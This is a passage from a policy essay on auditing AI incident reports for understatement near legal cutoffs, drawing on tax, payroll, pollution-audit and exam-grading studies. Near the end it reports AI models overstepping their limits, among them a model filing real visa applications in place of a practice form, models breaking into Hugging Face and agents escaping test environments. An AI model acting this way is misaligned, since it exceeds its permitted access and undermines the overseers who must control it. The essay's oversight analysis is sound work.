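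Companies can limit some kinds of harm while they are happening. For example, a company that could watch a running total of an AI agent's unauthorized payments could stop the agent at $990,000. For this kind of harm, a sharp drop at the cutoff would be weak evidence of false figures, so the auditor should analyze such harm separately from damage that companies can only estimate afterward.

### Checking the rest of the accounts

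A false total can also conflict with other figures in the same records. In Spain, a special tax office monitors firms with more than about €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates don't change at that threshold, but firms above it face closer scrutiny, as they might after an incident report, because the office has more auditors per firm and they are more experienced. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunched just below the threshold.

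The data covered 1995 to 2007 and contained 285,570 observations of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that firms near the line lowered their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or 1.6%. Rounding is an unlikely explanation because the bunching was similar in every year, even though the line went from a round one billion pesetas to €6.01 million when Spain switched to the euro.

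Firms could have stayed below the line by actually selling less or by hiding sales. To tell which, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared firms' spending on materials and wages as shares of reported revenue. A firm that deliberately sold less would be unusually productive for its size, so it would spend a smaller share of its revenue on both than firms with similar revenue. A firm that hid sales would have the costs of a larger business, so both shares would look too high. Firms that cheated more widely might also exaggerate their material costs and pay some wages off the books, since both reduce taxes.

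| Response by firms below the line | Materials as a share of revenue, moving up across the line | Wages as a share of revenue, moving up across the line |
|---|---|---|
| They sell less | Rises | Rises |
| They hide sales | Falls | Falls |
| They hide sales and misstate costs | Falls | Rises |
| Observed in Spain | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The result fits hidden sales combined with misstated costs, but not a purely real response. The wage share could also be higher above the line because firms with many workers found it harder to hide sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found almost no relationship between a sector's typical number of employees and its amount of bunching. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they compared 16 whole sectors, and firms within a sector can differ a lot.

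An auditor could compare the damage a company reports with something the company has less reason to understate, such as the number of computers it had to repair. If incidents usually cost about $2,000 per computer but those just below the cutoff cost only $1,700, the companies have probably left something out. If they had stopped the damage early, they would have repaired fewer computers at the usual cost per computer.

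Bunching in Spain was also stronger where sales were easier to trace. It was roughly twice as large among manufacturers of metal and equipment, which sell mainly to other businesses, as among shops, restaurants and hotels. Better auditors are a greater threat to a firm whose customers keep invoices. This complicates the earlier prediction that bunching shrinks when detection becomes easier. If investigators examine an AI company's logs only after it reports an incident, a company with complete logs may have more reason to avoid reporting than one whose logs contain little evidence.

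### Comparing two records of the same thing

Comparing two records of the same quantity can distinguish real changes from changes in reporting more directly. For instance, French firms cluster at 49 employees in tax returns but not in payroll records.

The firms could reply that errors in the payroll count had spread out a real cluster of firms with 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested this possibility in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, using data from 2002 to 2015. Random errors would make payroll records show 50 employees at some of these firms and 48 at others. Unusually many firms would then seem to declare one employee too few when the records showed 50, and one too many when the records showed 48. Only the first pattern appeared. Some firms declared exactly 49 employees even when payroll records put them more than 20 above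 the threshold.

The false figures had practical effects. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* workforce reached 50. It didn't jump when the payroll-based count reached 50, although the legal duty depends on a measure much closer to the payroll-based count. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the declared figure was often the only public one, so unions used it to decide which firms should have a council. A damage figure in an incident log could have a similar effect if everyone who later handles the incident starts from it.

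The second record for the 41 AI incidents might come from insurers. If their totals also cluster between $0.9 million and $1 million, the companies probably limited the damage. If the insurers' totals are spread smoothly across the cutoff, the companies' figures are too low, though the comparison can't show whether anyone lowered them on purpose.

### Uneven recording

Some companies measure damage more carefully than others, and the difference can be related to the kind of incident. *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs* (Barreca, Guldi and colleagues) found a similar problem in American birth records. Birth weights were recorded most precisely for the children of white and highly educated mothers, so the babies recorded at round weights were not typical of all babies. *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, 2011) used simulations to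 show that researchers' usual checks are poor at finding such problems.

Small companies without a claims department might round most of the estimates in their incident logs. An auditor could repeat the test using only companies that rarely give round figures elsewhere in their logs. If the pile just below the cutoff disappears, rounding by the other companies may explain it.

Large organizations may also detect more incidents. HIPAA Journal describes research suggesting that larger hospitals are more likely to detect data breaches, and that their breaches are more likely to reach the 500-person cutoff because they have more patients. These differences could distort the overall distribution of breaches, but detection should improve gradually with hospital size, so they wouldn't create a sharp change at 500.

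Reviewing only incidents above the cutoff is a more serious problem. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which handles US health data breaches, told Congress that it had opened investigations into all reported breaches affecting 500 or more people but only two smaller ones. An AI company might similarly send every estimate above $1 million to an outside accountant and accept the rest as they are.

If the accountant usually finds additional losses, reviewed estimates will rise. If each rose by 20%, an incident first estimated at $1.05 million would end up at $1.26 million, and the range from $1 million to $1.2 million would be empty. This gap could look like underclassification, but there would be no pile below the cutoff, and each bar above $1.2 million would hold about 20% more incidents than the curve predicts. The example log has no such surplus. It contains 11 incidents between $1.3 million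 and $1.4 million, as the curve predicts.

If the accountant corrects errors in both directions, however, honest reviews can create a pile just below the cutoff. Some incidents first estimated at $1.05 million will fall to $950,000, while incidents wrongly estimated at $950,000 will stay there because nobody reviews them. The resulting histogram can look the same as one produced by underclassification. To test for this, the auditor can have the same accountant review a sample of incidents just below the cutoff. If many of them rise above $1 million, the one-sided reviews are keeping reportable incidents out of the reports. The accountant has done nothing wrong, but if the company knows the reviews have this effect and still checks only incidents above the cutoff, the omissions are no longer an innocent mistake.

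### False cutoffs and moved cutoffs

An auditor can repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, such as $600,000 or $2 million, that have no legal effect. If the real cutoff were no different from 19 false ones, it would show the largest excess only 1 time in 20. Some of the false cutoffs should be as round as the real one, and all should be far enough from it that the excess at the real cutoff doesn't affect their results.

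A change in the cutoff provides better evidence because round numbers stay the same. If the state raised its cutoff from $1 million to $1.5 million, a cluster of figures caused by rounding or insurance limits would stay at $1 million, while one caused by the law would move to just below $1.5 million. That shift still wouldn't prove that the figures were false, since companies trying to limit real damage would also aim for the new cutoff.

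Incidents that ended before the announcement can settle that question. If the state announces the change without warning and applies it to reports that companies haven't yet filed, some companies will still be estimating damage from incidents that ended months earlier. They can't reduce that damage, so if their final estimates cluster below $1.5 million, they must have changed the estimates.

Spain had a second revenue cutoff, which changed over the years, for a lower tax rate. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching there, and called this remarkable because the rate was five percentage points lower. But the lower rate applied only to the first €90,121 of profit, later €120,202, so it saved a firm at most about €4,500 a year, later €6,000. The absence of bunching suggests that a legal cutoff alone doesn't make Spanish firms' revenues bunch. It is weaker evidence that firms cared more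 about auditors than about taxes.

Different cutoffs in different places allow a similar comparison. If one state required reports above $1 million and another above $2 million, strategic underclassification should produce a pile of incidents just below each state's own cutoff and none below the other's. California and New York don't allow this test because their cutoffs are the same. European records may help identify rounding, since a company that keeps its accounts in euros will tend to round to €1 billion, which differs from $1 billion in damage.

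SB 53's casualty cutoff changed while legislators were drafting the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July hearing, gives it as more than 100 people. In the committee's September analysis, the number was 50. This differs from moving a cutoff already in force, because no company ever had a duty to report at 100 and so none had a reason to keep its count there.

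No incident logs from before the change are public, either. Even if companies have such logs, the July draft covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so the two cutoffs applied to different events. An auditor with casualty lists from before 2026 could study what happened when the law took effect, but not when the number fell from 100 to 50. The abandoned figure of 100 would still make a good false cutoff, because it is even rounder than 50 and has no legal effect.

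### Estimates that fall only near the cutoff

Dated revisions let the auditor compare incidents near the cutoff with others in the same log. In this invented example, every incident's damage estimate was revised after the harm had ended.

| First estimate | Revised down | Revised up | Share revised down |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7–0.9 million | 12 | 20 | 38% |
| $1.0–1.2 million | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| $1.3–1.5 million | 8 | 13 | 38% |

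Most estimates away from the cutoff rose as companies discovered more losses, but 16 of the 20 just above it fell. If estimates there had the usual 38% chance of falling, 16 or more would fall less than once in 6,000 tries. A general habit of starting with high estimates can't explain this, because it would also have lowered the estimates in the other two rows.

The timing of a revision matters because a company can reduce the damage after its first estimate, for example by recovering stolen money, and revisions made during the incident could reflect that work. The auditor also has to rule out one-sided reviews, which would lower estimates at $1.3 million as well as those at $1.05 million. In the example, estimates in the higher range mostly rose, so such reviews alone don't explain the fall near the cutoff.

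| Observed pattern | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Similar heaps at other round numbers, and no excess once the round figures are dropped | Companies rounded their estimates |
| A broad hump below the cutoff that also appears in independent records | Companies limited the real harm |
| A gap above the cutoff, a surplus farther up and no pile below | Companies reviewed reportable incidents more thoroughly |
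| A pile that moves with the cutoff | Companies responded to the law, by reducing either the harm or the figures |
| A sharp pile in company records but a smooth spread in independent ones | The company figures are too low, for reasons the files may explain |
| Estimates that fall only near the cutoff, after the harm has ended | Strategic underclassification is likely, and the auditor should open those files first |

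## Auditing the incident files near the cutoff

An excess of incidents just below a cutoff doesn't show which ones a company understated. In the example of the $1 million state law, the bar below the cutoff held 41 incidents, and the curve predicted about 22. More than half of the 41 probably belonged there, so an auditor who picked one at random and accused the company of understating it would probably be wrong.

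To find the wrong figures, auditors have to recalculate the damage from invoices, logs and medical records. Where incidents are rare, this audit can replace the statistical tests. Seven incidents above $100 million are too few for a useful histogram around $1 billion, but an auditor can read all seven files.

### Choosing the files and hiding the answer

The auditor first decides which files count as near the cutoff. For a $1 million cutoff, a band from $0.8 million to $1.2 million is reasonable. The audit should also include any incident whose estimate ever exceeded $1 million, whatever its final figure. Otherwise, a company could keep a file out of the audit by cutting the estimate from $1.1 million to $600,000.

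The auditor then draws a random sample from the band around the cutoff, taking the same fraction of files from each side. If the auditor sampled only files below the cutoff, every error that changed the legal result would be one that had spared the company a report, so even an honest company would look biased. The auditor also draws a smaller sample from the rest of the log to see what the company's ordinary mistakes look like.

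Before the review starts, someone outside the review team removes the company's total, its legal classification and any memo that discusses the cutoff. A second team of accountants, doctors and engineers then rebuilds the severity figure from the source records. They follow written rules, for example on whether staff overtime counts, and produce a number with a range instead of a verdict on whether the incident was reportable. The files from elsewhere in the log also help, because the reviewers can't assume that every file is suspicious. The blinding won't be perfect, since anyone who knows the law will notice a total approaching $1 million.

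Rebuilding an incident file is a *back-check*, an independent repeat of a measurement or classification. Back-checkers make mistakes too, so two reviewers should separately rebuild some of the same files. If their totals typically differ by 8%, a 3% gap between the company's figure and theirs is not evidence of underclassification.

### How many files to read

Suppose that the band contains 200 files and the company has misclassified 20 of them. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of the 20 is

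180/200 × 179/199 × … × 151/171 = 0.032,

so the auditor has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. On average the sample will contain three.

If all 30 sampled files are classified correctly, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 17 of the 200 are misclassified. If the company had misclassified five files, a sample of 30 would miss all of them 44% of the time. The auditor would have to read 90 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

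Thirty files are also too few to show a motive. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, three errors will all favor the company by chance one time in eight, while five will do so only one time in 32. With a sample of 60, the auditor has a 78% chance of finding at least five of the 20 misclassified files, so 60 is a more sensible sample size when a company is under suspicion.

### Which way the errors run

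In this hypothetical audit, the second team reviewed 60 files near the cutoff and 30 from elsewhere. It counted a company's figure as wrong only if it differed from the team's figure by more than the reviewers usually differed from one another.

| Damage recorded by the company | Files reviewed | Company figure too low | Company figure too high | Wrong side of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8–1.0 million | 40 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
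| $1.0–1.2 million | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Other amounts | 30 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Ten errors changed the legal result, and nine of them let the company avoid filing a report. If errors were equally likely to go either way, nine or more of the ten would do so about 1% of the time. That assumption slightly favors the company. Smaller incidents are more common, so more of them can be overestimated, and honest errors should put a few more incidents wrongly above the cutoff than wrongly below it.

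The last row matters because some companies underestimate everything, as the railroads that GAO audited may have done. The errors away from the cutoff split five to six, so a general habit of underestimating isn't the obvious explanation. But 11 errors are too few to rule out a slight tendency to underestimate.

Auditors can also compare the sizes of the errors. If the nine rebuilt figures range from $1.02 million to $1.19 million but the company recorded all nine between $970,000 and $1 million, it made larger errors on the figures further above the cutoff. Carelessness would not explain that pattern, as with the French firms' headcounts.

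### Estimating the incidents nobody logged

To estimate how many incidents the company left out of its log, the auditor needs a second list, compiled from insurers, hospitals, customers and news reports without the company's help.

Suppose that the company's register has 60 incidents, the outside list has 40, and 24 appear on both. The register therefore contains 60% of the incidents that outsiders knew about. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, the total is

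60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

The two lists together contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The standard error of the estimated total is about 10, which gives a range of roughly 80 to 120. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incidents probably don't meet this condition, because a company has more reason to log an incident that outsiders already know about. The next table shows how large the resulting error can be.

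| Incidents | Actual number | In the register | On the outside list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely noticed | 40 | 30 | 28 | 21 |
| Little noticed | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| All | 160 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The auditor sees the same 60, 40 and 24 as before and again estimates 100 incidents, although there were 160. If the auditor can sort the incidents by how noticeable they were, the bias disappears in this example. The upper row gives 30 × 28 / 21 = 40 and the lower one 30 × 12 / 3 = 120. But an estimate based on three matches is very uncertain, and no outside list can include incidents that left no trace outside the company.

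The estimate can also be biased upward. This happens if a company logs incidents but pays the victims to keep quiet, because the outside list then tends to miss incidents that are in the register. Poor matching has the same effect. If the auditor fails to match four of the 24 shared incidents because the two sources describe them differently, the estimate rises to 120.

An auditor could use a good estimate of the number of unlogged incidents to decide how far to trust the register. The estimate wouldn't show how many of those incidents were above the cutoff, or whether anybody left them out on purpose.

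### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Independent auditors can contribute to misreporting, as they did in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and submit the readings to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since an auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for a false report.

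Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
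- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, but the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

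Near the end of the second year, Duflo and colleagues sent the same colleges to back-check a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks put only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

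Some of the factories that the auditors placed just under the limit were far below it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. A cluster of figures just below a cutoff can therefore include made-up ones that the company didn't need in order to comply, so an auditor of AI incidents shouldn't assume that every wrong figure there is too low.

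Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80% but didn't end false reporting, since 39% of its particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported compliance less often at factories under the new rules. This is good evidence that the false readings came from how factories hired and paid auditors rather than from a shortage of honest or competent firms.

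The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement, while the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits of AI incidents might similarly do little to change a company's behavior if its reports have few consequences.

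The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that many of these economists belong to. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence the choice.

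### Exam graders in New York

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, had a similar problem with no payments involved. Students needed at least 55 or 65 points out of 100, depending on the diploma, and teachers graded the exams of students at their own school. In math and science, they had to rescore any exam that first received 60 to 64 points.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. It used a polynomial to estimate how scores would have been distributed without manipulation, much as Chetty and colleagues had done for Danish taxpayers. Teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass mark, or roughly 6% of all exams. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students who took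 the history exam were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64.

The teachers could argue that they were correcting grading mistakes. Dee and colleagues reply that teachers who did so corrected only the mistakes that had cost students points, and only until the students passed. The researchers also found no jump in scores on the city's tests for younger students, which had important cutoffs too but which the state graded centrally.

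Two reforms ended the practice. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that had just missed a pass mark, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools began grading the exams at central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared. This is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized experiment, but the size and timing of the drops make other explanations unlikely.

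The teachers' motives are less obvious, but Dee and colleagues conclude that many simply wanted to help their students. Schools came under pressure to raise pass rates after 2002, but teachers had manipulated an even larger share of near misses before then, about 60%. In an experiment that paid staff for better results, the participating schools manipulated slightly less than the comparison schools. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10, perhaps because those students moved on without learning the basics.

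Staff at an AI company might understate an incident for ordinary reasons, such as sparing a colleague an investigation. An auditor who looks only for instructions from executives or for bonuses tied to incident counts would miss these cases. Comparing teams may work better. In New York, score manipulation in a subject persisted mainly where the same teachers stayed, so it seems to have depended on who was grading. If one team's figures keep landing just below the cutoff and another's don't, the auditor should start with the first team's files.

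The 2011 reform also supports a rule that companies that recheck damage estimates should either recheck all of them or choose which incidents to recheck at random.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and both leave the choice of auditor to the company. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. An organization can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. No company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

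A ban on payment for results wouldn't have solved Gujarat's problem. Auditors there had a reason to be lenient even without an explicit deal, because a factory that disliked its readings could hire another auditor the next year. SB 813 may even increase demand for lenient auditors, because it makes an audit under a recognized standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. A favorable report could therefore help a defendant considerably.

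The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. A review of how a company classifies incidents would probably count as such an audit. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, must keep their evidence for ten years, and can't stop employees from reporting misconduct to the attorney general.

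AB 1405 also requires the audit report to describe any important gaps in the evidence the auditor received. This could help if a company withheld its early damage estimates, but the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars the individuals involved from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

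The registry could still support a system closer to Gujarat's. The state could draw an auditor for each company from the list, pay the auditor from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and have a second auditor recheck a fifth of the files. AI companies are more complicated than textile plants, so a new auditor every year might spend most of its time learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. They also warn that the second auditors might eventually collude with the first, which is a greater danger in a field with few qualified firms.

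Auditing may not stay voluntary. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. The announcement doesn't mention who would select the verifiers, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is one of the most important details.

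The European Commission can investigate without waiting for a company to hire anyone. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and other information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission's most useful power for auditing incident files is the power to demand information. Testing a model can show whether it is capable of an attack, but not how many patients that attack injured. A request should name the dated estimates and casualty lists, because a company that only has to describe an incident can leave out the drafts. But the Commission's powers serve European law, so its officials have no particular reason to check whether a company counted 49 or 51 casualties for California, and confidentiality rules may keep them from passing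 the files on.

### What whistleblowers can add

Employees may know things the files often omit, including that an incident was never logged, that an earlier estimate existed, or what someone said in the meeting where the estimate was lowered. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, but the law's protections cover a narrow group of employees, as Winshell reported.

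An auditor should keep files that came from a tip separate from the random sample. If a whistleblower names six suspicious files out of 200 and all six turn out to be misclassified, the auditor has still learned almost nothing about the other 194. Mixing the six into the sample would make the estimate of the company's error rate far too high.

A tip can also be honest but mistaken. An engineer who saw the estimate fall from $1.1 million to $950,000 may not know that the company recovered $150,000 of stolen money that afternoon. The auditor should use the tip to decide which records to request, then judge the incident from those records.

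### Trade secrets, security and hindsight

Companies can reasonably object to opening these files, because incident logs can reveal how a model works or what a customer was using it for, which competitors would like to know. But much of the audit concerns invoices, repair bills and medical outcomes, which reveal little about the model. Reviewers need the technical logs mainly when the company disputes whether its model caused the harm, and they can read them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

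Keeping the files secure is a harder problem. A file on how an AI agent escaped a test environment might describe an unfixed flaw, and an auditor holding such files from several companies would be an attractive target for hackers. The auditor could postpone reviewing the most sensitive files until the company has fixed the flaw, if an outsider has already sealed a copy so that no one can edit it in the meantime. SB 813 requires the state to consider lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend a verification organization.

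The fairest complaint is that the auditor has months and knows the outcome, while the company may have had only 15 days to estimate the damage. The second team should therefore estimate the damage twice, first from the records that existed when the company made its decision, then from everything available now.

Suppose a company recorded $940,000 in damage on day 13, the records from that day support any estimate between $880,000 and $1.05 million, and the final damage was $1.2 million. The company's original figure was defensible, so the auditor shouldn't call it underclassification. But if invoices on day 60 brought the total to $1.2 million and the company never updated its entry, the auditor can fairly ask why.

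### From a pattern to an accusation

A regulator can correct the record without proving a motive. If a rebuilt figure is clearly above the cutoff, the company probably owed a report, and the regulator can ask for that report and an explanation. SB 53's fine for failing to report doesn't depend on intent either.

Claiming that a company *deliberately* understated an incident requires much stronger evidence than a statistical result for the whole industry, which doesn't identify the company. A result for one company is also weak evidence if the auditor has tested many. If 30 honest companies are each tested at the usual 5% level, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fail.

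Before publicly accusing a company of strategic underclassification, a regulator should have several of its files in which blind reviewers, using only records available at the time, put the severity above the cutoff by more than their own margin of error. The company's errors should favor it much more often near the cutoff than elsewhere. At least one file should also show how the severity figure was lowered, through either a revision without new facts or a message about avoiding a report. The company should then have a chance to respond, since it may have records the reviewers didn't see. A civil court would ordinarily require only that the state's account be more likely than not, but a public accusation can do damage long before a court hears the case, so regulators have reason to require stronger evidence.

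In the earlier example of a company's revisions, a lawyer brought the damage estimate below $1 billion by removing staff overtime. If the company leaves overtime out of every damage estimate, a regulator might dislike the policy but could hardly call it deceptive. If the company counted overtime in its $400 million and $600 million incidents and left it out only when the total had passed $1 billion, it would have to explain why it treated that incident differently.

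## Writing cutoffs that leave less room for understatement

Under SB 53, AI companies classify their own incidents, and a difference of one casualty can decide whether they must file a report. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, nevertheless said in November 2026 that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators could change the reporting threshold, the consequences of crossing it, or how much freedom companies have in measuring the harm.

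### A short report first

A law could require a short report for incidents above a low cutoff and a full report for those above a higher one. California could ask for half a page on any incident with 10 or more casualties or more than $100 million in damage, and keep the full report for incidents above its current cutoffs.

The state would then have records from both sides of the higher cutoff, which it needs for a bunching test. A company that cut an estimate from $1.05 billion to $990 million would also have to put the lower figure in a document officials could check. As in the earlier decision model, a higher chance of getting caught would narrow the range of incidents worth understating.

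The short report has to stay cheap. If it costs $200,000 in lawyers' time, companies have little reason to avoid it. But if every short report led to an investigation and bad press, most of the $20 million burden in the model would begin at $100 million instead of $1 billion. The bunching would also move to $100 million, where incidents are far more common.

Under the 1/*x* rule, the lower floors would bring in about ten times as many reports on damage and five times as many on casualties. If the tail falls as 1/*x*², the increases would be a hundredfold for damage and 26-fold for casualties. So few incidents come near the present cutoffs that even a hundredfold increase might leave officials with a manageable number of reports. They would need a way to decide which ones to follow up, and Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape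 how California manages AI risk for years.

### Several small steps

Legislators could also divide the burden among several cutoffs. In the decision model, understating damage by *d* million dollars costs *d*²/2,000 million dollars, so reducing the burden added at a cutoff from $20 million to $5 million halves the largest worthwhile understatement, from $200 million to $100 million.

The next table compares three ways of imposing the same $20 million burden. It assumes ten incidents for every $100 million of damage.

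| Design | Incidents understated | Average understatement | Total understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $20 million step at $1 billion | 20 | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Four $5 million steps, at $400 million, $600 million, $800 million and $1 billion | 40 | $50 million | $2 billion |
| A burden that rises evenly from $400 million to $1.2 billion | About 80 | $25 million | About $2 billion |

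In this model, smaller steps spread the understatement over more incidents without reducing the total. In practice the total would probably rise, because smaller incidents are more common and the new steps are all below $1 billion.

Steps still have an advantage over a single cutoff, since an incident recorded at $990 million would trigger the duties at the three lower steps instead of none. With an even rise, understatement removes the fewest duties, but an auditor would find almost no bunching because every company slightly understates every figure. China sorts accidents into four classes, and mines still understated deaths, usually by enough to drop one class. Two or three steps are probably enough.

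### Reporting when the range includes the cutoff

A company whose damage estimates run from $800 million to $1.1 billion can choose $960 million as its figure and not file a report. The law could require a report whenever the upper end of the range is above the cutoff. A company could then no longer avoid reporting by choosing the defensible method that gives the lowest estimate. If upper ends are usually 20% above the best estimate, the 1/*x* rule implies about 20% more reports.

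This moves the notch to the upper end of the range. The company could respond by declaring a range of $800 million to $990 million, so the law also needs a rule for how wide the range should be. For example, it could require companies to set the upper end so that the final figure exceeds it only one time in 20.

Officials could check the declared ranges across a company's whole log. Out of 40 incidents, about two should end up above the declared range. If eight did, the company's upper ends would be too low, since honestly set ranges would produce that many less than once in 1,000 tries. The check works with incidents of any size, which helps when very few are near the cutoff.

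### Counting rules and a duty to update

Fixed rules for valuing damage would give companies less discretion. A law could state that recovery work, staff overtime and ransoms count, that lost sales don't, and that a company can't subtract compensation. It could also set standard amounts, such as $2,000 for each computer repaired. A standard amount will be wrong for many incidents, but the company can't pick it after seeing the total.

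If such rules halved the spread of defensible estimates, a $100 million understatement would stand out as much as a $200 million one does now. In the decision model, that would have the same effect as quadrupling the expected penalty, without anyone having to catch more companies.

The law could combine all attacks within 90 days that exploit the same flaw into one incident, unless the company shows that they were separate. Three hospital attacks with 20 casualties each would then count as one incident with 60. Companies would still argue about whether two flaws were the same, but they would have to argue it to the state instead of settling it privately.

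Defining serious injury would do more to limit understatement than setting a time limit for counting later deaths. Deaths and serious injuries go into one total, so the total doesn't change when someone already counted as seriously injured dies. A time limit affects only people whose injuries the company first recorded as minor or missed. Overnight hospital admission is a good candidate for the definition because the hospital makes the decision and keeps the record.

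These measures don't help if the company stops counting in the second week. A company whose first estimate was below the cutoff has no report to amend. A law could require new estimates on fixed dates, such as days 15, 60 and 180, for every incident above the low floor. This would add little work, since a company handling insurance claims will be revising its figures anyway.

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals from June 2026, addresses part of this problem. Its 15-day period would start when a company discovers an incident or facts that would give it a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The company could not gain time by postponing its conclusion, as it might under New York's law. But it could still avoid discovering new facts by ceasing to investigate, so the fixed dates would still be useful.

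### Triggers based on what the system did

Legislators could base reporting requirements on an AI system's conduct instead of the harm it causes. OpenAI asked California for something like this in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face without triggering SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the request would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

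A company couldn't avoid this duty by lowering a damage estimate, but it could dispute nearly every word of the trigger. The visa applications an Anthropic model filed in 2026 are a good test of that wording. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

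Anthropic reported the episode itself. OpenAI's wording probably wouldn't have required it to, because filling out a public form doesn't bypass a security control. A trigger for loss of control might cover the episode, but a company could argue that the model used only the internet access it already had.

The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, has such a trigger. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The commentary interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but acknowledges that this isn't a lawyer's opinion. A company's lawyer might prefer a narrower interpretation.

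Conduct triggers could also produce a lot of reports. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, as California's complaint says it admitted, a rule like this would have required that one company to file more than 80 reports. That would be reasonable if each report were a half-page notice, but a full investigation of every incident would probably be too much.

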